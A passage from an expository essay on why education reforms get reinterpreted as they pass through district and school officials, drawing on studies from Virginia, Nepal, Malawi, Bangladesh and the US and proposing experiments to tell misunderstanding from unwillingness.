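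Leaders may also use new money for what they were already doing. From late 2023 Virginia gave its districts nearly half a billion dollars, primarily for frequent tutoring in small groups, to help pupils catch up after the pandemic. For *Sensemaking in the Program Stream*, Saltmarsh, Scribner and colleagues (2026) held 21 interviews with 19 district and school leaders in three districts. The leaders judged the policy by how well it fitted their existing programmes and what they thought local pupils needed, and reshaped it accordingly.

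This could mean that they saw the policy through the programmes they knew, that they preferred to spend the money on their own projects, or that they knew which pupils needed help and the state didn't. Saltmarsh and colleagues favour the first explanation, sense-making, and asked one participant from each district to challenge their reading of the interviews. That guards against misquoting people, but not against accepting a neat explanation that someone came up with afterwards.

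### Officials between the ministry and the school

Middle layers can also pass on instructions without interpreting them, because nobody expects them to do more. Olsen and colleagues found that regional and district offices in their four countries had little part in making policy or adapting new programmes to local needs. In the Kyrgyz Republic, where the government has been taking powers back from local offices, one person told the researchers that "Taking initiative is punishable". An official who believes this has a strong reason to pass on instructions word for word, even if they won't work in local schools.

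Nepal's 2015 constitution gave most control over schools to 753 local governments. Local officials said the national government still treated them as subordinates, while most national-level interviewees said local officials were unwilling or unable to lead. Interviewing both groups revealed this disagreement, but the interviews can't show who is right.

People in Malawi disagreed about whether decentralisation was working, partly because they meant different things by it. Satisfied people were talking about small decisions, such as which school should get a new building, while dissatisfied people were talking about larger changes. Researchers who asked in a survey only whether decentralisation was working would have recorded this as a difference of opinion.

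A district official in Malawi also described cases in which the district reports a teacher's misconduct, the central office does nothing for a long time, and the teacher stays in post on full pay. Colleagues conclude that the district doesn't enforce the rules. They misread the district's intentions, but their conclusion is reasonable given what they can see.

Researchers can give officials choices to make instead of asking about their priorities. The REACH Trust Fund's *Can Understanding How Middle Managers Make Decisions Help Design Effective Results-Based Financing* (2020) reports on a mobile phone game that 234 principals and 220 education officials in Bangladesh and Nepal played in 2018. In one question, they had about $940 to spend on either a larger class with good results or a smaller one with poor results. Fifty-four per cent chose the larger class, but 65 per cent recommended the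 smaller one when asked what they would advise a colleague to do.

At least 19 per cent must therefore have chosen the larger class themselves and recommended the smaller one. They had the same facts both times, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. They may have imagined the complaints that would follow if the decision were their own. More than nine in ten said that a school deserved more resources if parents were demanding better education, but only 52 per cent of principals and 38 per cent of district officials said the same of a school where pupils were learning little.

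About 93 per cent of officials said their main goal was to maximise learning, but when picking a good manager's priorities from a list, they most often chose keeping good records. Only 10 per cent gave high priority to setting goals for teachers. The game avoids some of the flattering answers people give in surveys, but players had nothing at stake and could still guess which answers sounded good.

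Staff turnover may make shared understanding harder to build. Peetz Stephens (2025), in *Schools Want to Make Better Strategic Decisions. What's Getting in the Way?*, reports a national survey of 90 American district leaders and 133 school leaders about obstacles to good purchasing decisions. A third blamed turnover for inconsistent teaching goals, and 32 per cent said that academic and finance leaders did not communicate effectively. If officials need years of discussion to understand a reform, as in Michigan, a district that replaces its curriculum staff every three years will have to keep restarting that discussion. The survey did not include teachers, so it can't show whether they noticed these problems.

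### Misunderstanding or unwillingness

The two explanations are hard to separate because familiar ways of working are usually also the easiest. A teacher who keeps her old worksheets may think they already fit the memo, or she may not want to prepare new lessons. Researchers could look for cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| What researchers could do | If people have misunderstood | If people want something else |
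|---|---|---|
| Pay teachers for correctly describing what the memo requires | They describe what they already do | They describe the memo correctly but do something else |
| Explain the programme better, without more checking | Teaching moves towards the programme | Teaching hardly changes |
| Lower the stakes attached to a report | The report hardly changes | The report becomes more candid |
| Look for mistakes that make extra work for the person | They are fairly common | They are rare |

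In the reading programme, the principal who cut the lessons to four and the teacher who cut them to two would both pass the paid test, since they knew the director wanted five. The colleague with the worksheets would fail it. The test would not show whether the teacher had a good reason for cutting the lessons or lacked time. To find out, researchers would have to give some teachers more hours or spend enough time in the classroom to see what her pupils needed.

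The evidence differs from one message to another. Teacher ratings became stricter when less depended on them, which suggests that evaluators knew more than they wrote. In the retelling experiment, by contrast, speakers had no motive to leave out how reliable a forecast was, and a one-line reminder stopped them from doing so. Many staff in Madhya Pradesh treated the school ratings programme as paperwork, which may have been a misunderstanding or an accurate view of what their superiors checked.

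The effect of better explanation is hard to separate from other influences. A director who visits a school three times to explain her programme also shows that she cares about it and might come back to check. If teaching improves, teachers may have understood the programme better or worried more about being checked. Zuckerman and Hebert studied a two-year programme in which university staff helped teachers and administrators in small and rural schools to carry out new reading laws. They found changes to timetables, more teamwork, and shared language and routines. The sense-making account predicts these changes, but two years of meetings also gave participants time, company and a reason not to let colleagues down. Spillane likewise found that teachers who understood the standards well had developed a sense of obligation to their group.

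Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning schools to receive extra explanation, extra checks, both, or neither. They would also need to observe lessons in all four groups rather than rely on teachers' reports. A district with thirty schools would have only seven or eight in each group, so several districts would have to take part.

Interviews and observation can't replace such an experiment. Researchers usually study a few places, often chosen because something interesting is happening there, as when Spillane picked five Michigan districts for their reputation for innovation. The researchers can describe how a misunderstanding arises but can't estimate the share of districts where it does. People also explain their decisions in ways that make sense to them afterwards, so a principal who has persuaded himself that the programme needs only four days will sincerely say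 so.

Before researchers can call a teacher's version of a standard a misunderstanding, they must decide what the standard means. The teacher may also have understood it and disagreed. To know whether the difference did any harm, researchers would also need pupils' results. Honig and Coburn based their review on 52 studies, reviews and descriptions of how district offices use evidence, and found that researchers had generally not examined whether using evidence helped pupils learn.
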